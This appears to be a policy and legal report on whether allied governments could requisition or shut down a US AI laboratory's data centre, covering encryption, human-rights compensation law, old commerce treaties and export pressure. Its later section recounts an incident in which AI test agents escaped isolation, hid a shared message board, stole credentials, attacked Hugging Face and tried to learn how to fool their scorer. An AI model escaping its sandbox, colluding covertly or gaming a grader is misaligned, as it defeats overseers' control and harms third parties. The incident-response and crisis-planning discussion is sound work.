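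The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closer because it deals with files. Chapter V lets public bodies with an "exceptional need" request data from companies. The clearest example is an officially declared public emergency, such as a pandemic or a major cyber-attack, when the body cannot get the data in time by other means. A large company must provide data for an emergency free of charge, and it has only five working days to refuse the request or ask for changes to it.

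The Act defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information. A ministry could argue that weights represent information from the model's training data, but the argument is strained. Legislators had in mind records that help officials understand and respond to an emergency, such as where people are travelling or which hospitals are short of beds. A ministry would want to use the weights as a tool rather than consult them for information about the pandemic.

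The Act also restricts requests for trade secrets to what is strictly necessary, and the public body must protect their confidentiality and erase the data when it no longer needs it. A company can refuse a request for data it does not control, so the US cloud company would have a strong case for refusing if it held only encrypted files. The request would then have to go to the laboratory.

A health agency could make better use of the Data Act by requesting hospital or laboratory data for a model it already had. Like the EU's 2024 crisis regulation, the Act leaves defence and national security to the member states.

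### Why having the servers does not mean having the model

The first obstacle on site is encryption at rest, the encryption of stored files. The laboratory's systems can release the decryption key only when a server has to load the model. An official who removed the disk would then have a few terabytes of unreadable data.

Encryption at rest does not protect the weights while a model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them to use them. Encryption in use, also known as confidential computing, is meant to protect them at that stage. The processor works inside an isolated area that even the machine's administrator cannot look into. Nvidia has built a version into its data-centre chips since the Hopper generation, released in 2022.

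Confidential computing also lets a server prove what software it is running. Before releasing a key, the laboratory's system can request a signed report from the hardware and check it against an approved list. If the ministry had replaced the cloud company's software with its own, the report would no longer match and the system would not release the key. The ministry would have every other machine it needed, but this system could be 5,000 miles away.

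These protections have limits. Encryption in use makes a system more complicated and can slow it down, so laboratories do not use it everywhere. Researchers have also found flaws in such systems. If a laboratory placed its best model abroad, a government with unlimited time in the building might eventually obtain the weights. The laboratory could be fairly confident that the weights would stay protected for the first few weeks, which matter most in an emergency.

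The data centre also depends on remote administration. The cloud company's administrators are in the United States, and some of the systems they use may be there too. If the company cut the connection, work already running on the chips might continue for a while, but people on site might not be able to start anything new.

Short-lived credentials would limit how long this lasted. Servers use digital certificates and passes to prove their identity to one another, and a careful operator makes these expire after hours or even minutes. The servers renew them automatically as long as the company allows it. If the company blocked renewal after a seizure, a model that was running when officials arrived could stop within hours without anyone on site touching it.

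A host state therefore could not rely on moving quickly to capture a working model. In response, the laboratory would need only to stop renewing the credentials and refuse to release any more keys.

### Three outcomes at the hypothetical site

What the host state gets depends mainly on how the two American companies react.

| | The companies cooperate | They withdraw but hand over the servers properly | They cut access and only local staff remain |
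|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's model | Works, with updates | Gone | Encrypted files at most |
| The 20,000 chips | Available at once | Available after new software is in place | Uncertain; some may be unusable |
| Staff the host must find | A small team to set priorities and check results | Engineers who can run a large cluster | The same engineers, and specialists to recover the machines |
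| Software | The companies' own | The host's own management software and model | The same, if the servers accept it |
| Spare parts | Normal deliveries | Stocks on site, then other suppliers | Stocks on site |

**Cooperation** gives the host state nearly everything it could want from the model. The laboratory would run it for the ministry, which would never see the weights. A health agency could be using it within a day or two. The companies would probably ask for a fair price, a promise not to interfere with the protected systems, and a written order to show their other customers. A laboratory might gladly help with vaccine research but rule out particular military uses, as Anthropic did with its own government.

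**An orderly withdrawal** might happen if the laboratory refused to serve the ministry but the cloud company wanted its hardware back in good condition. The laboratory would delete its files and leave. The cloud company would wipe the machines, hand over administrator access and explain the network layout. The ministry would then have 20,000 chips but no model weights. If it had a team ready and had tested its software in advance, it might get part of the site working in a week or two. With neither, it could easily need months. These are rough guesses, since no ministry is known to have tried this.

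The team might need only a few dozen experienced people, but a small country may not have many with the right skills. Most will already work for banks, universities or other cloud companies, which would also need them in a crisis. Norway could order some of them to take the job in a war, but Britain would have to rely mainly on persuasion and contracts.

**If only the local technicians remained**, the ministry could not log in to the servers, because the technicians would not have the cloud company's passwords. They could still maintain the cooling, replace failed power supplies and trace cables. The ministry might be able to wipe the servers and install its own software, but some cloud companies set up their servers to run only software they have approved, so the ministry's programs might not run. The host would then need help from the manufacturers, many of which are American or depend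 on American technology.

Hardware failures would be a nuisance over the first few months, and over several years they would leave the site with fewer working chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. At the same rate, 20,000 chips would produce nine or ten interruptions a day. Training is particularly vulnerable because one fault can stop work on thousands of chips. A ministry that used the chips to answer questions would lose only a small part of its capacity each time, and it could set some servers aside for parts.

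Power would be a constraint in all three cases. The site needs around 43 MW continuously, and its backup generators could supply that only until their fuel ran out. A government facing electricity shortages might prefer to run 5,000 chips on about 11 MW and leave the rest off.

### Running an open-weight model on the seized chips

The ministry does not need the laboratory's keys to use an open-weight model. It can download the files long before any emergency, keep them on its own disks and install them wherever it has chips. The developer's licence normally gives the ministry the right to run the model, although its lawyers should check for restrictions on military use.

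The site's chips would be more than enough to run a large model. A large open-weight model may have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about a terabyte. AI servers commonly contain eight chips, and eight recent Nvidia chips can have more than a terabyte of memory in total. Two servers would therefore hold one copy, with memory left over for processing requests. If the site uses the eight-chip design, it has 2,500 servers and could run around 1,250 copies at once, each serving many people. Even 5,000 chips could run about 300 copies.

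The best open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones, but they have usually trailed by months rather than years. A good open-weight model would probably be adequate for translating documents, summarising intelligence reports, answering staff questions or writing ordinary software. The closed models' lead matters more for difficult research, long autonomous tasks and advanced cyber defence, where a ministry using an open-weight model would be at a disadvantage against an attacker using the newest closed one.

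A model's origin could matter as much as its ability. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and a NATO defence ministry might hesitate to use one for military work. The ministry can run the model without sending any data to China, which removes the most obvious risk, but testing cannot rule out that the developers trained the model to behave badly in particular circumstances. American and European developers also publish open-weight models, so a cautious ministry could accept somewhat lower performance from a supplier it trusted.

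In a pandemic, the health agency might not want a general-purpose chatbot. Scientists designing a vaccine need programs that predict the shapes of proteins or simulate how molecules behave, and several good ones are freely available. Their main shortage would be computing time, so losing the laboratory's model would matter little to them if the chips still worked.

An open-weight model still needs people to run it. Engineers have to divide it among the chips, connect it to the ministry's data, control who can use it and notice when it gives bad answers. Laboratories that keep their weights private do most of this work for their customers. A ministry could practise it in peacetime by renting a few dozen chips for a weekend, without asking any American laboratory for proprietary information.

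However, an open-weight substitute would be useless to investigators in an AI emergency, because they would need the model that caused the harm and records of what it did. If the laboratory refused to help, seizing the servers might preserve some of that evidence, but it would probably be encrypted.

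## What would the host state owe, and what could the owner's government do?

A host state that used the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips for three months would probably owe at least what a customer would have paid to rent them, or about $130 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The American companies would ask for much more, especially if the laboratory had lost a training run or control of its weights. How much they received would depend on European human-rights law, general international law and some old commerce treaties.

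### Property under the European Convention

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions and covers foreign companies as well as local ones. Britain, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark have made the Convention part of their domestic law, so the US cloud company could sue in the host state's courts and go to the European Court of Human Rights if it lost.

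The article distinguishes between depriving owners of their possessions and controlling how they use them. Confiscating the servers would be a deprivation. A three-month requisition would probably count as control of use, because the company would get its machines back. An order to switch the chips off would probably also count as control of use. States normally have to pay for a deprivation. For control of use, payment is only one factor in deciding whether the state has struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's interests. A laboratory whose model was attacking hospitals might therefore get no compensation for a short shutdown.

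The European Court of Human Rights also interprets "possessions" more broadly than English law interprets "property". It has included trade marks and business goodwill, so model weights might qualify even if an English judge considered them information rather than property.

Article 1 does not mention compensation, but in February 1986 the European Court of Human Rights held in *James and Others v. The United Kingdom* that taking property without paying "an amount reasonably related to its value" would normally be disproportionate.

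Five months later, the court applied that test to nationalisation in *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986). Britain had nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies under an Act of 1977. It paid the owners based on what their shares had been worth during a reference period that ended more than three years before the takeover, with no adjustment for inflation. The court still ruled against the owners, holding that the Convention did not require full compensation and that it would accept Parliament's judgment unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

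*Lithgow* would give limited help to ministers who requisitioned a data centre. The court accepted that a state may use different standards of compensation when it nationalises an industry than when it takes a single plot of land. Requisitioning one company's servers is closer to taking the plot, and a ministry would struggle to justify it as economic reform. A ministry that copied the 1977 formula might also pay too much, because the formula would use a price from three years earlier and AI chips usually lose value quickly.

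British courts still use the value test. Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* describes a recent case in which ministers ordered the LetterOne group to sell a broadband company because the group's Russian owners posed a national security risk. LetterOne sought more compensation than the sale had raised, because buyers had known it was being forced to sell. The Court of Appeal confirmed that compensation should normally be reasonably related to value. The American companies could rely on that test without having to answer suspicions about their owners.

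Foreign owners can also argue that international law entitles them to compensation. Article 1 allows a state to take property only under "the general principles of international law". In *James*, the European Court of Human Rights quoted a 1952 resolution in which European governments accepted that these principles required them to compensate foreigners for expropriation. The court concluded that only foreigners could rely on this part of the article. An American company might therefore be entitled to more compensation than a British one that lost identical servers.

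### What a wartime derogation changes

Article 15 lets a state temporarily suspend some of its duties under the Convention (known as derogating) in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It can suspend the protection of property, but not the ban on torture. The state must tell the Council of Europe what it is doing, and British ministers would also need to make an order under the Human Rights Act. Estonia and Latvia were among the countries that derogated during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Britain did not.

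A derogation would do little to reduce what the state owes. It permits only what the crisis "strictly" requires, and a war seldom makes it impossible to pay a foreign company eventually. A state could more easily justify skipping the usual valuation procedure, or paying after the war, than never paying. Article 15 also does not allow a state to break its other international obligations, so any duty to pay under customary law or a commerce treaty would remain.

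### The dispute over "full" compensation

Customary international law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, allows a government to expropriate foreigners' property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. States have disagreed about the amount for almost a century. In 1938 Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, told Mexico that it owed American owners "prompt, adequate and effective" payment, which capital-exporting countries take to mean full market value. In 1962 the UN General Assembly called instead for "appropriate" compensation, which leaves room to pay less.

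Britain would find it awkward to argue for the lower standard. According to a Lords debate in Hansard (1986), its lawyers asked the court in *Lithgow* to declare that the shipbuilders' compensation met the "prompt, adequate and effective" test. British companies also own a lot of property abroad, and other governments could quote any argument that ministers used against the Americans. Norway has a similar problem because it won full market value for its shipowners in 1922.

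The dispute matters more for confiscation than for temporary use. If the state returned working chips after 90 days, both sides could start from the market rent. They would disagree about losses beyond the rent, and about whether to use a rent that had doubled because of the emergency.

A host state would generally owe no compensation for switching off a dangerous model if the measure was reasonable, even-handed and meant to protect public safety. The American companies would struggle to show that an order to stop an attack on hospitals was a disguised expropriation. They would have a better case if ministers kept the site closed after the danger had passed.

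### Old treaties with the United States

A modern investment treaty lets a foreign company bring its own claim against the host state before international arbitrators. The United States appears to have no such treaty with any of the five countries. Some older treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation protect American property, and *Reviving the Treaty of Friendship* (Coyle and Yackee, 2017) notes that most such US treaties remain in force.

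| Host state | Treaty with the United States | Protection against a taking | Main difficulty for a US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1928 | Due process and "just compensation" | The clause mentions nationals, not companies |
| Finland | 1934 | The same | The same |
| Denmark | 1951 | Prompt payment of the property's "full equivalent" | An exception for essential security |
| Sweden | Parts of a 1783 treaty may survive | An old clause on the seizure of ships and goods | Uncertain whether that clause is still in force |
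| United Kingdom | 1815 | Probably only general protection for trade | No clear rule on compensation |

Norway's treaty is the most relevant to Narvik. In the text published by the United Nations, the Norwegian version of "just compensation" is *full erstatning*, or full compensation, so Norwegian ministers would find it hard to argue for paying less. However, the clause protects the property of "nationals", and a separate article gives companies legal recognition and access to the courts. Norway could argue that its negotiators never promised companies compensation. The US government would probably reply that a company's property ultimately belongs to its shareholders. Either country can end the treaty, but only with a year's notice, which is too long to help in a sudden crisis.

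Finland's promise in the League of Nations' *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Consular Rights* (1934) is worded almost identically to Norway's. Hull signed the treaty for the United States four years before his letter to Mexico.

Denmark's treaty is much stronger. The *Denmark Friendship, Commerce, and Navigation Treaty*, published by the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance unit, requires the state to arrange how it will determine and pay compensation by the time it takes the property. The treaty expressly covers companies, and its protocol extends the protection to interests they hold indirectly. That could help the laboratory as a tenant, and a US parent whose Danish subsidiary owns the servers. Another clause prohibits unreasonable measures that impair an American company's rights in the "technology" it has supplied. The company's lawyers would cite this clause if officials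 copied the weights.

But the Danish treaty does not prevent either government from taking measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". Denmark would rely on this exception in a war. Invoking it would not settle the matter, because disputes under the treaty go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if diplomacy fails, and in other cases the ICJ has examined for itself whether measures under a similar clause were necessary. A pandemic would fit the exception less well than an invasion. The treaty's protection of property does not extend to Greenland.

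The State Department's list of treaty countries for visas includes Britain under a convention of 1815, which applies only to British territory in Europe and dates from a time when the two governments were mainly concerned with shipping and tariffs. In Britain, the American companies would do better to rely on the Human Rights Act, especially because British courts do not normally enforce a treaty that Parliament has not put into a statute.

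The United States has already taken one ally to the ICJ over a requisition. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an electronics factory whose owner, an Italian subsidiary of the American company Raytheon, was about to close it and dismiss the workers. An Italian official later annulled the order. The US government claimed compensation under its commerce treaty with Italy, but the court rejected the claim in 1989, 21 years after the requisition, largely because the subsidiary had already been close to bankruptcy. The owner of a profitable data centre would find it easier to prove that requisition had caused its losses.

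### Working out the claim

Using 20,000 chips for 90 days comes to 43.2 million chip-hours, or $129.6 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Rents vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract. At $2 the total would be $86.4 million, and at $5 it would be $216 million.

This sum covers the chips, and more than one company might have a right to part of it. Suppose the laboratory had signed a long contract at $2 an hour and the market price had since risen to $3. The cloud company would lose the $2 an hour it was due, or $86.4 million. The laboratory would lose the $1 an hour it was saving, or $43.2 million. Together they should receive $129.6 million. If each received the full market price, the state would pay twice for the same chips.

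The state could also deduct costs that the companies avoided. The site would use roughly 93,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in 90 days. If the rental price normally included power but the ministry paid the grid company itself, it could subtract about $5.6 million, assuming a price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

The American companies would then add their other losses. All the amounts below are illustrative.

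| Part of the claim | Assumption | Amount | Would the law pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the chips | 90 days at $3 an hour | $129.6 million | Very probably |
| Restoring the site | Two more weeks out of service | $20.2 million | Probably, with good records |
| A lost contract | The laboratory leaves with two years to run, and the cloud company re-lets the chips at $2.50 | $175.2 million | Perhaps in part |
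| A delayed training run | A new model comes out three months late and would have earned $200 million a month | $600 million | Probably not |
| Disclosed weights | The laboratory's model loses $2 billion in value | $2 billion | Only if the state took or leaked them, and then uncertain |

The total is about $2.9 billion, more than twenty times the rent. A host state should expect the companies to first claim about this much, then settle for far less if officials acted carefully.

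**Rent and repairs** are the easiest losses to recover because they have a market price and the state has had the benefit. Under the Compensation (Defence) Act 1939, Britain's wartime government paid owners of requisitioned land the rent that a tenant would have paid, plus the cost of repairing damage, but not their lost business profits.

Compensation for **the lost contract** is harder to assess because it depends on why the laboratory left. If the contract allowed the laboratory to leave after 30 days without service, the requisition clearly caused the loss. If the laboratory had been planning to move anyway, the state would owe little. Even the Danish treaty's generous formula covers the equivalent of "the property taken", which need not include every later loss of business.

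A claim for profits lost from the interrupted training run would probably fail, because nobody can be sure when the unfinished model would have been ready, how good it would have been or how many customers would have bought it. The host state would also ask why the laboratory had not rented chips elsewhere. If the laboratory had done so, its claim for the extra rent would be much more convincing than its claim for lost profits.

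Disclosure of the weights is the largest risk for both the host state and the owner. If officials never obtained a readable copy, the state would owe nothing for disclosure. If they copied the weights, ran the model for three months and deleted it, the state should probably pay something like a licence fee. If the weights leaked to a competitor, returning the disk would not undo the damage, and a court would have to estimate the value of the lost secrecy with few comparable sales as a guide. A prudent ministry would leave the weights alone to avoid a liability it could not estimate.

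Delay would add to the bill. Five years of simple interest at 5 per cent would increase the $129.6 million by $32.4 million.

### Contracts and insurance

The contracts between the companies determine who bears the loss before any government pays. Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. These clauses often cover government orders. The cloud company would then owe the laboratory no damages for the missing chips, and the laboratory would normally stop paying for them.

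The companies could also agree in advance who claims compensation and how to share it, whether the cloud company must offer equivalent capacity in another country, and how soon it must tell the laboratory about an order. The laboratory would want the right to delete or lock its weights as soon as officials arrived. Host-state law might override that right, particularly if investigators wanted the model as evidence, but an automatic lock could already have taken effect.

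Under the lenders' terms, a requisition might count as a default on a loan like the one for the Narvik site, even if the state was paying a fair rent. Paying monthly would help a host state avoid bankrupting its data-centre industry.

Ordinary property insurance often excludes war and government seizure. Companies can buy political-risk insurance against expropriation, but policies often have a waiting period, commonly around six months, before a temporary seizure counts as a loss. A 90-day requisition could therefore end before the insurer owed anything. The American companies might not have bought such cover for Norway or Britain, since both look like safe places to own property.

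### Computers that belong to a foreign state

If the US government owns the machines, Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 would normally prevent courts from ordering their seizure unless the US agrees in writing or uses them for commercial purposes. These rules mainly restrict courts, and a minister might not need a court order to requisition the machines. But taking another government's military or intelligence computers would be a serious breach of its sovereign rights, and few ministers would try it with an ally.

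Embassies have more explicit protection. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's premises and the property in them immune from requisition. Consulates have slightly less protection, because a separate 1963 convention allows the host to expropriate their premises for national defence if it pays promptly and in full.

None of this covers the hypothetical site's privately owned servers and weights. The cloud company's hardware would not become state property just because the US government was a customer. Even state ownership might not protect a business, because under the Danish treaty an enterprise that the US government owns or controls cannot claim immunity in Denmark for its commercial activities.

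### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia wanted copies of its most important government databases abroad, in case an attack destroyed or cut off those at home. It chose a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* notes that Luxembourg's best sites were certified to keep working through unplanned faults and that Estonia had nothing equivalent.

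Estonia could have relied on the Vienna Convention, but nobody knew whether a court would treat a rack of servers like an embassy. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask explains that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. The two governments signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017, and Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017) contains the full text. Its main provisions would suit model weights well:

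- the premises are "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution";
- Luxembourg's officials, including its police and soldiers, need Estonia's approval to enter, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures;
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process;
- the data count as Estonian state archives, with the same exemption from requisition as the premises, and Estonia may encrypt its communications;
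- if communications fail, the site gets the same priority as an embassy;
- either country can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment to Estonia's representative alone.

Disputes under the agreement go to three arbitrators. The agreement gives people no immunity, so Luxembourg could still prosecute a technician who broke the law there. Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

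An American laboratory could not simply sign such an agreement, because the Estonian version protects state-owned property. The US government could lease a secure room, own the servers in it and let the laboratory run its model there. Alternatively, the host state and the United States could agree to protect the weights of named private companies. This would be more practical for a commercial site, but the host's parliament might ask why a foreign company deserved the privileges of an embassy.

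The emergency exception would need the most work. It suits a fire, when firefighters cannot wait for permission from Tallinn. It is unclear whether a model attacking hospitals would count as an emergency that allowed officials to enter, or what they could do once inside. A better agreement for AI would let the host order a shutdown of the model and cut the power if nobody complied, but would still forbid the host to copy the weights. The host would give up weights it probably could not decrypt anyway, and would keep the authority to stop the model, which it would need most.

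The agreement could exempt most of the servers from requisition. A host might promise never to touch the weights but reserve the right to rent 5,000 chips at an agreed price in an emergency. Both governments would then know what the host could take. Breaking the agreement would also damage a host's reputation more than using a vague wartime statute would, which would matter especially to Luxembourg because it sells itself as a safe place for other countries' data.

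### Diplomatic claims

Without an investment treaty, the American companies would need the US government to take up their case. This is called diplomatic protection, and the companies would normally have to try the host state's courts first. The US government would then control the claim and could drop it in exchange for something unrelated, such as the use of an air base.

The ICJ held in 1970 that a company's nationality generally depends on where it is incorporated, not on who owns its shares. If an American company's Norwegian subsidiary owned the servers, Norway could argue that the United States had no right to claim for them. At Narvik, the British government would be the natural claimant for Nscale's chips, and the American government for Microsoft's right to use them.

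Diplomatic claims can also take decades. Christoffer Hannevig, a Norwegian shipowner who was not part of the 1922 award, said he too had lost shipbuilding contracts in the American requisition of 3 August 1917. The U.S. Department of State's *Claims convention between the United States and Norway signed March 28, 1940* set out a procedure for his claim but did not take effect until 1948. Negotiations failed, and the case could go to court only after Congress allowed it. Chief Judge Jones of the US Court of Claims records that lawyers argued it on 2 October 1958, more than 41 years after the requisition.

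The threat of a claim that a later government might have to answer in the 2060s would not deter a minister who needed chips urgently, but it does give officials a reason to keep records and pay a fair rent.

### Export licences and technical support

The US government could put much more pressure on a host state through chips and software. American export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, including when it changes hands abroad. The Commerce Department could refuse licences for new chips and spare parts, or put the ministry or its appointed operator on a list of organisations that need a licence for American goods. It could also bar the cloud company from providing updates or remote administration.

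An allied host normally gets easy access to AI chips. In January 2025 the US government published a rule on these chips that placed all five countries in its most favoured group of 18 allies and partners. It abandoned the rule four months later, but the rule showed how readily it could rank allies, and a country that seized American servers could expect a lower rank.

Withdrawing support would harm the host state within hours. Refusing to sell it new chips would take longer to have an effect but could do more damage, because it would delay every other data centre the country was planning. China used similar pressure successfully over Nexperia. The US government would not have to show that the requisition was illegal, since states are generally free to stop selling to each other.

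The threat to cut off the host is less credible when it and the United States are fighting on the same side. Cutting off a Norwegian ministry that was using the chips to support American troops would harm both countries. American chip and cloud companies would also lose sales, and their other foreign customers would see how easily the US government could cut them off too. The US government would probably try a private warning first, and that might be enough.

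### Trade retaliation

Tariffs are a less targeted response. Under section 301 of the Trade Act 1974, the US Trade Representative can investigate a foreign government's unreasonable treatment of American commerce and impose duties on that country's goods. The investigation can take up to a year, so a 90-day requisition might end before the tariffs began. Tariffs would still be useful against a government that refused to return the machines or pay for them.

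As EU members, Sweden, Finland and Denmark have more protection from tariffs than Britain and Norway. The EU can respond for all 27 countries with its own duties or with its 2023 law against economic coercion. Britain and Norway would have to negotiate alone. Norway sells much of its oil and gas to Europe, which would limit the damage, but its fish exporters would resent facing tariffs because the defence ministry had taken 5,000 chips.

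## Would a host state seize compute in a war, a pandemic or an AI emergency?

An allied government would be most tempted to seize the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips in a war and would have the least reason to do so in a pandemic. In an AI emergency, it might order the site to stop but would gain little by taking possession. These are judgements, because no government is known to have faced any of these situations with an AI data centre. The table shows the most likely legal route in Britain and Norway.

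| Scenario | Host | Power that fits best | Purpose | Layer | First obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | UK | Emergency regulations allowing requisition | Use | Servers and chips, with the local firm's services | Administrator access, which is in the United States |
| War | Norway | Military requisition act of 1951 | Use | The same, with compulsory work for technicians | The same |
| Pandemic | UK | Emergency regulations, if renting fails | Use | Computing time on about 5,000 chips | Showing that ministers could not rent it |
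| Pandemic | Norway | Business preparedness act of 2011 | Use | The same | Showing that a lack of computing time is a supply crisis |
| AI emergency | UK | Emergency regulations, or a clause 43 direction if the site's own systems are compromised | Stop | The running model, or the electricity | Finding out where the agents are running |
| AI emergency | Norway | Rules under the emergency act of 1950 | Stop | The same | The same, then showing a danger to national security |

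### War: the law takes hours, the software takes weeks

If an attack destroyed the armed forces' own data centres, ministers in either country could authorise requisition the same day to provide computing power for analysing intelligence, planning supplies and translating intercepted messages.

The host state's forces would still need someone to run the chips. Even if the US cloud company cooperated fully, officers would hesitate to put secret material on machines that civilians in another country could log in to. They might prefer to wipe some of the servers and install their own software, which would take time even with a prepared team.

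Norway is better placed to have such a team because it can name and train people for posts in peacetime. Mason describes how Britain entered the Second World War with ministries it had already planned in shadow form, including one for economic warfare. Britain has no shadow ministries today, so the Cabinet might have to decide during a war which department would run the chips.

Military use would also make the site a lawful target. An enemy that had just destroyed the forces' own computers would probably try to destroy the site's too, so the cloud company would risk losing its hardware as well as three months' rent. The risk of attack gives the host a reason to spread its work over several sites, which is easier to arrange by contract than by seizure.

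### Pandemic: a few thousand chips for a few months

Many epidemic models run on ordinary university computers. Health agencies would want AI chips mainly for drug and vaccine research, which takes months and leaves time to negotiate. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 5,000 chips for 90 days would cost $32.4 million. If the crisis tripled the price, they would cost about $97 million, still far less than a serious pandemic.

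Companies might even donate computing time. In March 2020 the White House and IBM set up a consortium through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others offered free computing to Covid-19 researchers.

In a pandemic, a government short of computing capacity would have less reason to seize it than France had to seize Swedish masks, because a scientist in Lyon can use a chip in Texas. A health agency that found no capacity at home could rent it abroad, subject to the rules on patient data. Seizure would make sense only if every government was bidding for the same chips and companies had begun turning foreign health agencies away.

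### An AI emergency: the attack on Hugging Face

Part of the AI emergency scenario has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do.

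The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but since May some had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after an outage, which wiped the messages. The timeline below follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents rebuild their message board and regain access to the internet |
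| 10 | One agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | They gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster; a security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |

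The agents went from stolen credentials to administrator access in about two days. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents stopped the activity on its servers. They had already begun to contain the damage and reconstruct the attack, using open-source models, when OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July (OpenAI (2026)). OpenAI did not know then that its own agents were responsible. It wrote as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

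Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand their significance.

The explanation for the attack also changed. OpenAI first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A minister who had to justify an order in the first week would have relied on a partly mistaken account of why the agents attacked.

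### Would it have counted as an emergency in Britain?

If the same agents had been running at the hypothetical site in Britain, their attack would probably not have met the Civil Contingencies Act's definition of an emergency. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data from a technology company, but did not cut off health care, money, energy or any other service on the Act's list. The definition includes threatened damage, so ministers could have argued that agents this capable might attack a hospital next, but they would have had little evidence.

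If the target had been the computer systems of several large hospitals, the definition could have been met by 12 July, but ministers would not have known whom to order. They could not have learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on the victim's servers. By then OpenAI was stopping its own tests, so the government would have struggled to show that it needed to compel the company.

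Norwegian ministers would have had the same problem, because they too would have needed to know which data centre to switch off.

The attack removes one doubt about clause 43 of the British bill, which concerns threats to a company's own systems, because OpenAI's agents damaged OpenAI's systems while escaping and again afterwards. In a similar case, ministers might have sound grounds to direct the laboratory, if the law applied to it and they could show a risk to national security.

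An order to provide information might have done more than a shutdown power. If a government had required every large laboratory on 16 July to check whether the agents were its own, OpenAI might have identified them before they took over the research cluster on the 19th. But this is only one case. Ministers would have much better grounds for cutting the power if a laboratory denied responsibility or could not stop its own agents.

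### What researchers want governments to prepare

Ten months before the attack, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had called for such powers. According to TIME, it wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Restricting public access would not have helped against OpenAI's agents, because the model mainly responsible was never public.

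Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the centre's claim that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The claim is too sweeping for a declared emergency, when ministers can make almost any regulation they can justify. It is more accurate for the days before anyone can prove serious damage.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt a stock market, for accidental loss of control, such as when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, the paper recommends that authorities escalate from isolating particular machines to denying the system compute and finally cutting power to critical infrastructure.

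The July attack had features of both. Agents with separate tasks began to cooperate without anyone planning it, and they also hid what they were doing. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap. The attack was also minor by his standards, because his framework covers catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

His warning about ending a shutdown too soon is more directly useful. He argues that officials must remove the threat before they relax containment, or the crisis will start again. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board almost as soon as the company repaired the software and restarted its tests. If a host state switched off the hypothetical site for a weekend, the problem might return when the site restarted, unless the laboratory had found and removed the cause.

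Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, base planning on what a government must be able to do rather than on which crisis is most likely. One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect the model, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need over compute providers.

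The team listed 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios, but had time to rate only 13 of the capabilities. They judged that a government could improvise just one of those 13 during a crisis. By their ratings, containing deployed AI systems would change the outcome in 32 per cent of the scenarios without placing an intolerable burden on others, compared with 4 per cent for mobilising institutions. But mobilising institutions was useful in far more scenarios, so they would start by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis. The ratings are the team's own judgements, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

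Their most relevant remark for a host state is that a compute cut-off is easier "where the compute sits". Britain could reach the hypothetical site even if the laboratory refused to respond.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, suggests that states draft crisis agreements in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until the agreements come into force. This would suit Britain and the United States well, because they could settle now whom a British official should call about an American model, before agreeing whether Britain may switch it off.

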